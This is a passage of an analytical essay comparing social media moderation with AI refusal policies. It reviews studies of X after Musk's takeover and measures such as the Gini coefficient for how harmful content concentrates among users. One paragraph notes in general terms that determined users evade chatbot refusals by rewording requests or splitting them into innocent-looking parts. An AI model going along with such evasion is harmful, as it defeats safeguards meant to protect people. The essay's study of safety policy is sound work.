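# Whether loosening an AI model's refusals concentrates misuse among a few heavy users: a comparison with social media moderation

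## Loosened moderation, loosened refusals and the argument that links them

Social media moderation is a platform's rules on what users may post and its enforcement of them by removing posts, reducing their visibility or suspending accounts. An AI developer's refusal policy is comparable. It consists of the rules and training that determine which requests a model declines, including any filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Companies loosen and tighten both. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (later renamed X) in October 2022 and relaxed its moderation, researchers reported that hate speech increased on the platform and that well-connected accounts played a prominent role. By analogy, one might predict that if a developer lets its model refuse less, a few heavy users will account for most of the harmful output.

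The forecast matters because a developer can refuse less and rely on bans only if a few people produce most of the harm. If thousands of people each produce a little, bans prevent hardly any of it, and the developer has to rely on refusals.

### What moderators can do, and what X changed

Removal takes a post down. Reduced visibility leaves it up but keeps it out of search results and recommendations, so fewer people see it. Suspension applies to the whole account and blocks new posts from it, either temporarily or permanently. Platforms often arrange these tools as escalating penalties. Twitter, for example, counted strikes under its civic integrity policy on misleading election claims. It could label a post, limit its visibility, remove it or suspend the account, and it made the suspension permanent after more than five violations.

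X has since moved to milder penalties. HIIG's *Two years after the takeover* (2024), an overview from a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, traces the changes through an archive of platforms' successive rulebooks. X now mainly restricts the reach of posts that break its rules, under the slogan "Freedom of Speech, Not Freedom of Reach". It keeps suspensions and permanent bans for severe violations, such as illegal activity, violent threats, targeted harassment and spam. *What Are the Politics of a Platform?* (Stray, 2026) cites X's own transparency reports, which show that the company suspended 104,565 accounts for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022 and 2,326 in the second half of 2024. These counts don't measure how much hateful conduct there was on X.

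On 24 November 2022, Musk also announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or engaged in egregious spam, after about 72% of voters in a Twitter poll supported it. Banares (2022) reported in *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts* that Musk had already restored several prominent accounts, including Donald Trump's, despite an earlier promise to wait until the company had formed a moderation council. According to Stray, the amnesty reinstated most previously suspended accounts. It therefore changed who was on the platform, whereas softer penalties changed what happened to users who broke the rules.

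A third group of changes concerned false information. X dropped its policies on misleading claims about COVID-19, wars and other crises, and election results. In November 2025 it partly reversed course by expanding its civic integrity policy and listing the events the policy covers, including elections, censuses and major referendums (Sifaoui, 2025, *X expands and restructures its Civic-Integrity Policy*).

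X's definition of hateful content stayed largely the same throughout these changes. The company still prohibits attacks on people based on race, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion, disability and similar characteristics. The main exception is that in April 2023 X deleted its specific ban on misgendering transgender people or calling them by their former names. So someone who posted a racist attack in 2021 and another in 2023 generally broke the same rule both times, but faced a lighter penalty in 2023.

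X did not loosen every rule. It extended its child safety rules to cover physical as well as sexual abuse. Accounts of its violent speech policy differ, though they rely on the same archive. HIIG describes a policy that expanded to cover all threats, where Twitter's had covered only threats of serious physical harm, while Global Voices reported that on 25 October 2023 X narrowed the policy and softened its penalties. The two accounts may start from different dates, since a company can widen a rule and later narrow it. "Loosened moderation" is shorthand for several changes made at different times, and a study that compares X before and after October 2022 captures all of them together.

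### How a refusal policy takes effect

A chatbot answers in seconds, so a developer has to settle most of its refusal policy before anyone asks anything. The first step is to filter the training data. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, removes child sexual abuse material from the text and images its models learn from. Later, in post-training, the developer teaches the model how to respond to requests, including when to decline. The boundary usually separates what the model will say about a subject from what it will leave out. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI trains its models to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, but to discuss violence for historical or educational reasons without operational detail. A developer can loosen refusals at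 this stage by allowing a whole class of requests or more detail in the answers. Either change takes a new round of training, which can also affect how the model responds to requests the developer didn't have in mind.

Some developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first published its version, the Model Spec, in 2024. It separates hard rules, which no user can override, from defaults, which hold until someone asks for something else. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. The guidance against abuse is a default, so a user who asks the model to insult them in fun should generally get the insults. A developer can loosen a written specification by deleting a hard rule, narrowing it, or turning it into a default.

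On X, enforcement changed while the written rule on hate mostly stayed the same. With an AI model, the text can change first, and the behaviour may follow later or only in part. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually writes the text to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, that training may lag behind the text, and that no training covers every situation. This makes it hard to date a loosening precisely enough to compare misuse before and after.

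Editing a model's system prompt, for instance to say that sexual or violent fiction is acceptable, can loosen the model's behaviour the same day because it requires no retraining. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation with a user. The model's developer may write one, and so may a company that builds a product on the model. In OpenAI's scheme, such a company's instructions outrank the user's but cannot override the hard rules.

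Filters sit outside the model. OpenAI runs classifiers, programs that sort content into permitted and prohibited kinds, on text, images and audio in real time. It also uses blocklists and matches files against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Some newer filters take their rules in plain language. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers written policies that developers can give to a safety model as a prompt for classifying content. A developer can loosen a filter by dropping a category, requiring more certainty before it blocks, or switching it off. Because the layers overlap, loosening one may change little. For example, if a model no longer refuses to draw a violent image, a filter can still block the picture.

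The policy can also differ between users of one service. Since August 2026, OpenAI has placed people it estimates to be under 18 in a stricter version of ChatGPT, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. Here too, announced rules are a poor guide to how the model behaves. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 test prompts, run before and after the launch. The refusal of explicit sexual roleplay held up, but other protections failed and some got worse.

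Account enforcement is separate from all of these layers. It means warning, restricting or banning a user for a record of violations, whereas a refusal declines a single request and leaves the person free to try again. OpenAI's automated systems flag conversations or accounts, trained staff review them in context, and the company may then disable the account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that in June 2025 the company banned the person whom Canadian police accuse of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. This distinction between enforcement and refusals matters for any comparison with X, where much of the loosening consisted of fewer suspensions and an amnesty. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot would be a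 developer that stopped banning people, but a developer can cut refusals and still ban people as before.

### A loosening and a tightening

In the last week of March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT through GPT-4o and relaxed its rules on images. Joanne Jang, who led the company's work on model behaviour, described the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. For example, OpenAI replaced its blanket restrictions on depicting public figures with an opt-out, which left it to them to object, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*. The programmer Simon Willison called this a notable relaxation on 27 March (Willison, 2025).

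OpenAI had moved its written rules in the same direction a month earlier. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), published on 12 February, embraced "intellectual freedom" and encouraged thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, while keeping the bans on detailed bomb-making instructions and on violating people's privacy. OpenAI has not carried out every loosening it announced. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an erotic mode for adults in October 2025, but the company had shelved it indefinitely by March 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported.

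On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced tighter limits on ChatGPT amid growing scrutiny of chatbots' risks to young users and of AI companies' part in detecting threats. ChatGPT would answer questions about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators in less detail, even if the same facts were available on other websites. It would not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, and would avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks did. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Teenagers face a further limit on practical information about weapons and security systems, even when a question looks harmless. OpenAI planned to start introducing the safeguards within a few weeks.

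Part of the announcement ties refusals to a person's record. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused. It will also be able to end a chat in which a user seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after this happens several times. These measures affect people who keep returning to the subject the most. The limits on questions about past attacks, by contrast, apply equally to a student who asks once and someone who asks every night. A developer could expect different people to respond depending on whether it loosened only the limits that apply to everyone or only those tied to a record.

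### The argument and its rival

The inference from X to AI models has three steps:

1. Loosened moderation concentrated hate among influential accounts.
2. Loosening a model's refusals is alike in the respects that caused this.
3. So loosened refusals will concentrate harmful output among heavy users.

The first premise is true only if the looser rules caused a larger share of the hate to come from influential accounts, meaning those whose posts reach many people because of their followers or their position in a sharing network. Evidence that these accounts were prominent after the change is not enough to show this, because they may have been just as prominent before it.

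The argument begins with influential accounts and ends with heavy users, so its second premise assumes more than it seems to. Influential accounts stand out by their audience, whereas heavy users stand out by how much they produce, whether or not anyone else sees it. Most exchanges with a chatbot have no audience, although Grok, the chatbot on X, can post its replies and images in public. To extend the argument from influential accounts to heavy users, a defender needs a cause that does not depend on followers.

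One plausible mechanism is uneven demand for harmful material. Most people probably want none, some are curious, and a few want a great deal. Rules hold back the last group most, since its members run into them most often. On X, these would be the people whom moderators kept suspending and whom the amnesty let back in. With a chatbot, they would be the people whose requests the model keeps refusing. Once the refusals stop, curious users make an image or two and lose interest, while keen users keep going. The model also does the work that used to limit how much one person could make in an evening.

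The rival prediction is that loosening refusals would spread misuse to many casual users, because refusals mainly stop the people who are least determined. Someone who asks on a whim for a degrading picture of a classmate will often drop the idea if the model refuses. A determined user will reword the request, split it into innocent-looking parts, or move to another tool with fewer limits. On this view, removing refusals changes little for determined users and a great deal for everyone else. Heavy users might still produce more misuse than before, but their share of the total would fall as newcomers added to it.

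Both predictions allow for more harmful output overall, so a rise in the total would not show which is right. They differ on how many users produce any harmful output (participation) and how much each of them produces (intensity). Testing them against each other would require counts of harmful outputs per account from before and after a change in refusals, with account enforcement held steady or at least recorded. Developers are best placed to compile such counts. OpenAI announced in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but it gave no number of chats ended or of accounts paused or banned, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out. The company has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report, with data on the second half of 2026, in early 2027.

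## What it means for harmful content to be concentrated

Calling harmful content "concentrated" may refer to any of four quantities. The total is the number of harmful items, such as hateful posts or abusive images. Participation is the share of users who produce at least one. The top share is the fraction of harmful items that comes from a stated group of the most active accounts, such as the top 1%. Reach is how many people see the items, or how many views and shares they get. Any of these can change while another stays the same. For example, the number of hateful posts can double because the same users post twice as many or because twice as many users post them.

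Reach can be measured by how many people may have seen at least one item of harmful content, or by that content's share of everything they saw. In 2017, Facebook reported that content from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll operation, had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 presidential election. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *What Public Discourse Gets Wrong About Social Media Misinformation*, this content made up only about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds.

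### The top share and the Gini coefficient

To find a top share, rank the accounts from most to least active, add up the harmful items from the first k accounts and divide by the total:

top share = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₖ) / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here x₁ is the number of items from the most active account and n is the number of accounts. For the top 1%, k is 1% of n. Statisticians call this measure the quantile contribution and also apply it to income and emissions, as *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics* (2025) explains.

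The Gini coefficient, originally a measure of income inequality, describes the whole distribution in one number. It is 0 when every account produces the same amount and close to 1 when one account out of many produces everything. *On the bias of the Gini estimator* (2025) defines it as the average difference between two randomly chosen values, divided by twice the mean. Bernasco and Steenbeek (2016), in *More Places than Crimes*, a paper on how crime clusters in cities, give an equivalent formula that is easier to calculate:

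G = (2 × (1y₁ + 2y₂ + … + nyₙ) − n − 1) / n

This time the ranking runs from the least active account to the most active, and each y is an account's share of all items.

Suppose 91 accounts post hate on a hypothetical platform in one month. One posts ten hateful items and the other ninety post one each, so the top account posts 10% of the total. The platform then loosens its rules, and the number of hateful items increases. The table compares three ways this increase could happen.

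| Change | Hateful items | Accounts posting any | Top account's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 91 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Everyone doubles | 200 | 91 | 10% | 0.09 |
| Only the top account posts more, reaching 60 items | 150 | 91 | 40% | 0.39 |
| 100 newcomers post one item each | 200 | 191 | 5% | 0.04 |

Suppose the top account posts 10% of the hate on a platform. If every account doubles its hateful posts, the total doubles but is no more concentrated, because each account's share stays the same. If only the top account posts more, raising its share to 40%, the total grows by 50%. If 100 new accounts double the total instead, the top account's share falls to 5%. Banning the top account would therefore remove 40% of the hate if that account caused the rise, but only 5% if the new accounts did.

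Both measures also depend on which accounts the researcher includes. If the invented platform has 1,000 accounts, 909 of them posted no hate in the first month. Including them raises the Gini coefficient from 0.09 to 0.92. The top 1% is then ten accounts with 19% of the hate, rather than one account with 10%. Bernasco and Steenbeek note that criminologists who study offenders have generally included only people who offended at least once. Either choice can be reasonable, but a comparison over time has to use the same one throughout.

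The top 1%'s share is hard to interpret when the number of offenders grows. If the number rises from 10,000 to 20,000, the top 1% grows from 100 accounts to 200, so its share could hold steady even as the original 100 accounts' share fell. Researchers also choose different cut-offs, which makes their results hard to compare. Bernasco and Steenbeek therefore recommend publishing the Lorenz curve, a graph that shows the top share for every possible cut-off.

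### Who posts toxic content in ordinary times

Kumar, Hancock and colleagues collected 2.2 billion Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 for *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022). They scored the English ones with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how toxic a text is. About 929,000 accounts, or 3.1% of those that commented, posted at least one toxic comment. These accounts wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit, toxic or not, and most of their comments were harmless. They also wrote every toxic comment in the study, because the researchers counted toxic comments only from accounts that had posted at least one with a very high score.

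Heavy posting barely correlated with toxicity (r = 0.01), even though the 3.1% of accounts that ever posted a toxic comment wrote more than ten times their share of comments. Someone who comments thousands of times has many chances to lose their temper once, so heavy commenters are more likely to be in that group even if they are no more hostile than anyone else. Banning the whole group would have removed a third of Reddit's comments.

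Toxic posting was uneven among the abusive accounts. The median account posted six toxic comments, and the mean was about 15. About 16,000 accounts, fewer than 2% of the abusive ones, posted at least 100 each. Together they posted at least 1.6 million of the 14 million toxic comments (11%), and possibly much more.

Kumar and colleagues also sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three types, based mainly on the proportion of an account's comments that was toxic, not the number. "Occasional abusers" made up 72% of these accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments, while "serial abusers" made up 4.3% and wrote 3.1%. The median serial abuser had posted only 25 comments of any kind, compared with 521 for the median occasional abuser, so some of the accounts that wrote the largest number of toxic comments may be classed as "occasional." These percentages are therefore weaker evidence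 against concentration than they seem.

The profiles labeled "top 1% toxic" may not be the ones that post the most toxic tweets. *A longitudinal study of the top 1% toxic Twitter profiles* (2023) ranks 138,000 profiles by the median toxicity score of their tweets. A profile with only 20 tweets, all hostile, would rank above one with 500 hostile tweets and 5,000 friendly ones, although the second posted 25 times as many hostile tweets.

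*Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a small, prolific group produces most harmful content. Its survey participants guessed on average that 41% of Reddit accounts had posted severely toxic comments, which the paper compares with the 3.1% from the Reddit study. That 3.1% measures how many accounts posted any severely toxic comments, not how unevenly the comments were distributed among those accounts. The paper also cites evidence that 1% of Reddit's communities produced 74% of the conflict on the site, but a community can have thousands of members, so the conflict did not necessarily come from a few users.

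The 3.1% figure also depends on the cut-off score. Kumar and colleagues required a score above 0.9 to call an account abusive. When Lee and colleagues reanalysed the data, the figure rose to 13.9% with a cut-off of 0.8 and 33.1% with a cut-off of 0.5. Many of the additional accounts were probably harmless. Kumar and colleagues had checked samples by hand from accounts they did not call abusive, and only 29% of the comments flagged at 0.8 and 19% of those flagged at 0.5 were really toxic. True participation on Reddit was therefore probably above 3.1% but well below a third.

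*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (Saveski, Roy and Roy, 2021) found toxicity more widely spread. It analysed 58.5 million tweets from 2018 and 2019 in conversations around five news outlets and 1,430 candidates in the US midterm elections. Over 40% of users posted at least one toxic tweet. However, the cut-off for counting a tweet as toxic was only 0.531, and arguments about politics and news are probably more heated than most of Reddit, so the contrast with Reddit's 3.1% is weak evidence of a difference between the platforms. The paper also grouped users by how many toxic tweets they had posted. The middle groups contributed the most, at 15% to 18% of toxic tweets each, and the paper concluded that toxicity was dispersed among many low to moderately toxic users. The most active users had a smaller proportion of toxic tweets than users who tweeted little.

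*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) uses a random sample of about 433,000 US accounts and a stricter toxicity cut-off of 0.8. A small fraction of users posted a disproportionate amount of the toxic content, but a significant fraction posted at least some. Toxic posting in general perhaps follows this pattern, with a few accounts producing far more than the average and many occasional contributors together producing a lot.

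Software can make the distribution much more extreme. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ten of 30,528 authors produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items, according to *Form Without Function* (2026). The top author posted near-duplicates of one text, apparently from a template. But *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that most toxic content on another network of AI agents came from moderately toxic accounts, as Saveski and colleagues had found among people.

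### Why a skewed distribution doesn't show that a policy caused it

In almost everything people do online, a few users account for a disproportionate share of the activity. In Saveski and colleagues' data, about 40% of users posted a single tweet while a few posted a great many. If 1% of users write 30% of all posts, and every post is equally likely to be hateful, the same 1% will write about 30% of the hateful posts however strict the rules are.

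Harmful posts may be concentrated partly because posting in general is. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (2026) reports an experiment with 73,136 social media users. Before the experiment, participants averaged 417 posts a month with a median of 133, so the mean was about three times the median. For hate posts, the mean was 3.9 and the median was 0.86, a ratio of about 4.5. By this rough measure, hate was more skewed than overall posting, which was already very skewed. About four-fifths of the hate posts were reposts, so a researcher who counts only original posts could get a different list of top accounts.

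Engagement with hateful tweets was already highly concentrated on Twitter before Musk relaxed its moderation. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied tweets from 21 September 2022, the month before the takeover, and found a Gini coefficient of 0.89 for early engagement across hateful tweets. Someone who first measured this in 2023 could easily have mistaken the existing concentration for an effect of the takeover.

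To show that a looser policy concentrated harmful content, a researcher needs to measure the top users' share of that content before and after the change, using the same definition of harm and equal periods. It also helps to track harmless posts, or a similar platform whose rules stayed the same. If the top 1% of users increased their share of all posts by as much as their share of hateful posts, the cause probably had little to do with the rules on hate.

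News events can look like effects of a policy. Kumar and colleagues compared three days at the start of May 2020 with three days at the end of the month, after the murder of George Floyd. Toxic comments on Reddit rose from 68,000 to 91,000. The number of active abusive accounts barely changed, from 332,000 to 347,000, so the rise came mainly from existing accounts posting more toxic comments. If Reddit had changed its rules that month, someone making a simple before-and-after comparison might have attributed the increase to the new rules.

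### How samples and duplicate accounts distort the measures

A short sample can make harmful content look more concentrated than it is. If 1,000 accounts each post one hateful item a year, at evenly spaced times, then two or three accounts produce all the hate on a typical day, even though all 1,000 contribute equally over the year. Bernasco and Steenbeek give an example of ten crimes in ten places, one in each, which has a Gini coefficient of 0. Deleting half the crimes at random raises the coefficient to 0.50. Their correction compares the data with the most equal distribution possible for that number of crimes, which brings the coefficient back to 0.

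If a researcher looks only at accounts that posted something hateful, a short sample tends to make hateful content look less concentrated than it is. An account that posts ten hateful items a month and an account that posts one will often both appear with a single item on the day of the study, which hides the difference between them.

Small samples can understate concentration even when each account's count is accurate. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous values make up much of the total. They used a power law, where the chance of exceeding a value x is proportional to 1/x^α. The true share of the top fraction q is then q^((α−1)/α). With α = 1.1, which they chose to resemble the distribution of wealth, the top 1% has about 66% of the total. The average estimate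 of this share was 41% in samples of 1,000 and 58% in samples of a million. Small samples usually miss the largest values. When a sample does include one, the value also adds to the total, which limits how much the top share rises.

The bias shrinks quickly as the tail gets lighter, and harmful posting may well have a lighter tail than wealth. Where the bias does apply, the measured top share can rise as a platform or dataset grows, even if nobody's behaviour changes. Splitting the data also lowers the estimate. *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables* (2015) gives an example in which ten countries of 1,000 people each have an average Gini coefficient of about 0.71, but pooling the same people gives 0.75. It would therefore be wrong to compare an average of separate countries before a policy change with a worldwide figure after it.

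Many Twitter studies relied on a free data stream that returned at most 50 matching tweets per second. *Variation across Scales* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2020) compared limited and almost complete collections of two weeks of tweets containing words associated with bullying. The limited collection caught 53% of the tweets, missed 26% of the users and distorted the ranking of the most active ones. The users it missed were mostly people who post little. If each tweet has a 47% chance of going missing, someone who posted once disappears almost half the time, while someone who posted ten times disappears less than once in a thousand. The stream therefore undercounts how many people take part, though the paper shows how to estimate the true counts from the incomplete ones.

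Duplicate accounts hide how concentrated posting is among people. If the top poster among the 91 accounts had posted once from each of ten accounts, the data would contain 100 accounts with one item each. The top account's share would be 1% and the Gini coefficient would be 0, even though one person would still have posted 10% of the hate.

Bans can create duplicate accounts, because some people return under new names. A person banned four times in a year may appear as five moderately active users. If the platform stops banning people, the same person can keep one account and appear as a single heavy user. The top users' measured share would then rise even if this person posted as much as before. Researchers who study a change like X's, which reduced suspensions, need to consider this possibility.

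### Influential accounts and heavy users

Some accounts are both influential and heavy users, and common measures can blur the difference between the two. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026) identifies "superspreaders" on Twitter with an h-index, a score borrowed from the ranking of scientists. An account scores at least 10 if ten of its tweets got at least ten retweets each. An account with a single tweet can't score above 1, even if a million people retweeted it, and an account that nobody retweets scores 0 however much it posts. Accounts with high scores therefore post a lot and get retweeted a lot. If their scores rise after a policy change, the cause could be more posting or more retweets.

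*Retweet communities reveal the main sources of hate speech* (2021) measures users' influence separately from what they post. It plots each user's influence against the proportion of their tweets that is unacceptable, and calculates a Gini coefficient for influence alone. Readers can therefore check whether the most influential users also have the highest proportion of unacceptable tweets.

Tonneau and colleagues found that a small share of hateful tweets drew most of the engagement. In the first ten minutes, 67% of the 706 hateful tweets in their representative sample received no engagement, while the top 11% received 80% of the total. These figures rank tweets rather than accounts, so they don't show that influential accounts were responsible. They do suggest why moderators might care more about reach than volume. The researchers estimated that preventing 80% of the engagement with hate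 would cost 7.9% of Twitter's revenue, while reviewing 80% of hateful tweets would cost 16.6%.

An AI model's heavy users and the accounts that spread its harmful output can be entirely different people. Suppose someone with 40 followers asks a chatbot for a single degrading picture of a politician and posts it. A celebrity shares it, and five million people see it. The person who made the picture used the chatbot only once, and the celebrity may never have used it. Banning the maker afterwards would do little. A refusal could have prevented the picture, and the social media platform could have limited its spread by making it less visible. Reach is highly concentrated here, but the developer's records would contain only one harmful output.

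Suppose a heavy user makes 5,000 sexualized pictures of a colleague and shows them to nobody. Measuring harm by views would put it at zero, even though the colleague never agreed to any of the pictures. Measuring it by outputs is also flawed, because many of the 5,000 may be attempts at the same picture. A study could attribute a different share of misuse to the heaviest users depending on whether it counts requests, finished pictures or people depicted, so it has to use the same unit before and after a change in refusals.

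Measured concentration depends on whether "user" means a person or an account. Someone who makes five harmful images with each of 200 accounts has made 1,000 images and is a heavy user for the purposes of the argument about demand, but account records show 200 light users. The accounts may also look influential if they share one another's posts. A developer that can link the accounts, for example through payment details, should count them as one user. If it can't, the top ten people still produce at least as large a share of the harmful content as the top ten accounts, provided that each account belongs to one person. But a company that builds an app on a model may send all its customers' requests through a single account, which makes thousands of casual users look like one very heavy user.

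## How much hate speech rose when platforms relaxed their rules

The longest study of hate speech on X around the time of Musk's purchase found that it rose by about half. *X under Musk's leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025) examined English-language posts from 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023, covering almost ten months before the purchase and all of Musk's time as chief executive. The reported increase is in total hate speech and doesn't show how many accounts were responsible for it.

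### Hateful posts on X

The researchers sampled five randomly chosen five-minute windows each day. They collected posts containing a term from a list of slurs, then scored them with Perspective, the tool used for the Reddit figures. They discarded posts that scored below 0.7 for toxicity or were probably sexually explicit. They filtered the posts because people also quote slurs to condemn them, or use them about themselves. Hand checks found that 44 of 100 posts were clearly harmful before the filtering and 91 of 100 were afterwards.

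To check whether people were simply posting more of everything, they also collected ordinary posts containing "thing", "any" or "tell", three very common words.

| Weekly average | Before the purchase | After the purchase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Ordinary posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
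| Likes on ordinary posts | 64.0 million | 84.6 million | +32% |
| Likes per hateful post | 2.4 | 2.7 | +13% |
| Likes per ordinary post | 9.3 | 10.0 | +7% |

Hateful posts rose by 50%, or by about 38% relative to ordinary posts. Without the worst week, the 50% rise falls to 44%. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42%, those with homophobic slurs by about 30%, and those with transphobic slurs by about 260%.

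The paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4% in its introduction and 24% in its results section, but the weekly totals printed beside the 24% figure differ by 32%. Likes on hateful posts did grow faster than likes on ordinary ones, but probably by much less than a comparison of 70% with 4% suggests.

The weekly numbers of hateful posts are estimates scaled up from 175 minutes of data a week, so each collected post represents about 58. On average, the researchers collected roughly 38 hateful posts a week before the purchase and 56 after it. Over a year and a half, that is enough to establish an overall rise. The figure for transphobic posts is much less certain because it starts from a baseline of about two collected posts a week.

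The method also catches only blatant hate. By this method, there were about 2,200 hateful posts a week before the purchase. Tonneau and colleagues, who had people read and label a sample of tweets, estimated about 225,000 hateful original tweets a day across eight languages in September 2022. The amount of hate expressed in code or without slurs could have changed differently.

### Why the purchase may not have caused all of the rise

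Hickey and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular policy. It began just before Musk bought Twitter, while the old rules and staff were still in place. They suggest that users may have expected him to allow such posts because he had said he would loosen moderation. A US midterm election followed shortly after and probably prompted additional hateful posts.

The largest spike came in April 2023, during a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement featuring Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer. X deleted its ban on misgendering the same month, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the rule change from that of the boycott.

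Other counts also reflect both political events and anticipation of the takeover. According to Stray, the first count after the takeover found that tweets with hate terms jumped from 84 per hour in the preceding week to 398 per hour after midnight on 28 October. The rate soon fell again, perhaps almost to its earlier level. A longer series from Tufts University, covering March 2022 to January 2023, shows that slurs became more common some weeks before the acquisition. It also shows an earlier peak in anti-LGBTQ+ posts in spring 2022, during the debate over the "Don't Say Gay" bill and before Musk owned the company. Stray concludes that the acquisition had a somewhat temporary effect, possibly no larger than that of political events.

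It is hard to establish how temporary the rise was. Stray describes a collapse in the summer of 2023. Hickey and colleagues found that hate speech stayed high until at least May that year, but their data end on 9 June, so they cover only the start of any fall and can't show whether it lasted.

Hickey and colleagues also had no similar platform with unchanged rules to compare with X. Amalia Álvarez Benjumea, of the Spanish research council CSIC, made this criticism in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025). Without an adequate comparison group, she said, the growth could reflect particular events or a change in who uses X. Walter Quattrociocchi, of Sapienza University in Rome, was more sceptical, arguing that toxic behaviour is remarkably stable over time, however individual platforms change their policies.

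### Whether fewer people saw the hate

X argued that hateful posts might increase but fewer people would see them. On 23 November 2022, Musk posted a graph with the claim "Hate speech impressions down by 1/3 from pre-spike levels", where an impression is one view of a post. The company promised to release the data weekly, but Stray found only one further graph, from March 2023, and no definition of hate speech or description of the method.

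Musk's claim that total views fell by a third is compatible with a rise in posts, because total views are the number of posts multiplied by the average views per post. If posts rise by 50%, total views fall only if average views per post fall by more than a third. For total views to fall by a third, average views per post would have to fall by more than half.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering changed what people saw but not what they wrote.

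Two figures from 2023 support X's version of events. The company gave its internal list of more than 300 slurs to Sprinklr, an analytics firm, which examined every public post from January and February that contained one of them. Sprinklr judged the words in context and found that toxic posts received a third as many impressions as non-toxic ones. In July, X said that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts for hateful conduct and that labelled posts received 81% less reach than a "healthy post".

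Sprinklr's result, which Stray takes as apparently direct evidence that X's demotion of hateful posts worked, is weaker than that because it includes no figure from before the purchase. In Hickey and colleagues' data, the average hateful post got about a quarter as many likes as an ordinary one both before and after the purchase. The gap in views in early 2023 may therefore predate the purchase.

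The 81% figure has the same weakness, and it covers only posts that X found and labelled. Suppose the number of hateful posts rises by 50%, and labelled posts lose 81% of their views while the others lose none. Total views of hateful posts would fall only if X labelled more than about 41% of them. At the daily rate that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for September 2022, 700,000 posts is about three days' worth of hateful posts.

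Hickey and colleagues found a borderline increase of 13% in likes per hateful post, though likes should have fallen if X had successfully hidden those posts. In a study that Stray also reviews, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and CASM Technology used trained classifiers to identify antisemitic tweets from June 2022 to February 2023. They found no change in likes and retweets per antisemitic tweet after the acquisition. But the number of these tweets rose and had not returned to its old level by the end of the study, so total engagement with antisemitism increased.

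There is also some evidence that hateful tweets became more visible after the takeover. Digital Planet's *Here's Proof Hate Speech Is More Viral on Elon Musk's Twitter* examined the 20 most popular tweets containing possible hate terms in each of three categories, before and after the takeover. The Tufts group judged one of the 60 earlier tweets hateful, compared with 15 of the 60 later ones. But the earlier tweets were drawn from about eight months and the later ones from less than three weeks, so a tweet needed much less attention to make the later lists. The ranking also counted followers, so it partly measured who was posting.

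Likes are an imperfect substitute for views. Hickey and colleagues checked them against the view counts available for 2023 posts and found a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for reposts. Posts with more likes therefore tended to have more views in 2023, but a like may not have represented the same number of views in 2022. Álvarez Benjumea noted that X changed its rules on who could see and like posts during the study. The periods also differ, since Sprinklr's two months came before the April spike, at a time when the number of hateful posts was also falling. Stray therefore thinks that both X and its critics may be right.

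To settle the question, someone would need to compare how often hateful posts were viewed before and after the purchase, using one definition of hate. Only X has the earlier view counts, because it began displaying them publicly after the purchase. The later counts are now expensive to collect, because X ended the academic access that researchers had relied on, and subscriptions that include samples of all posts start at $42,000 a month. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, including its failure to give researchers access to data. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, thinks the study by Hickey and colleagues may be one of the last extensive studies of its kind.

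### How much hate Twitter removed before the change

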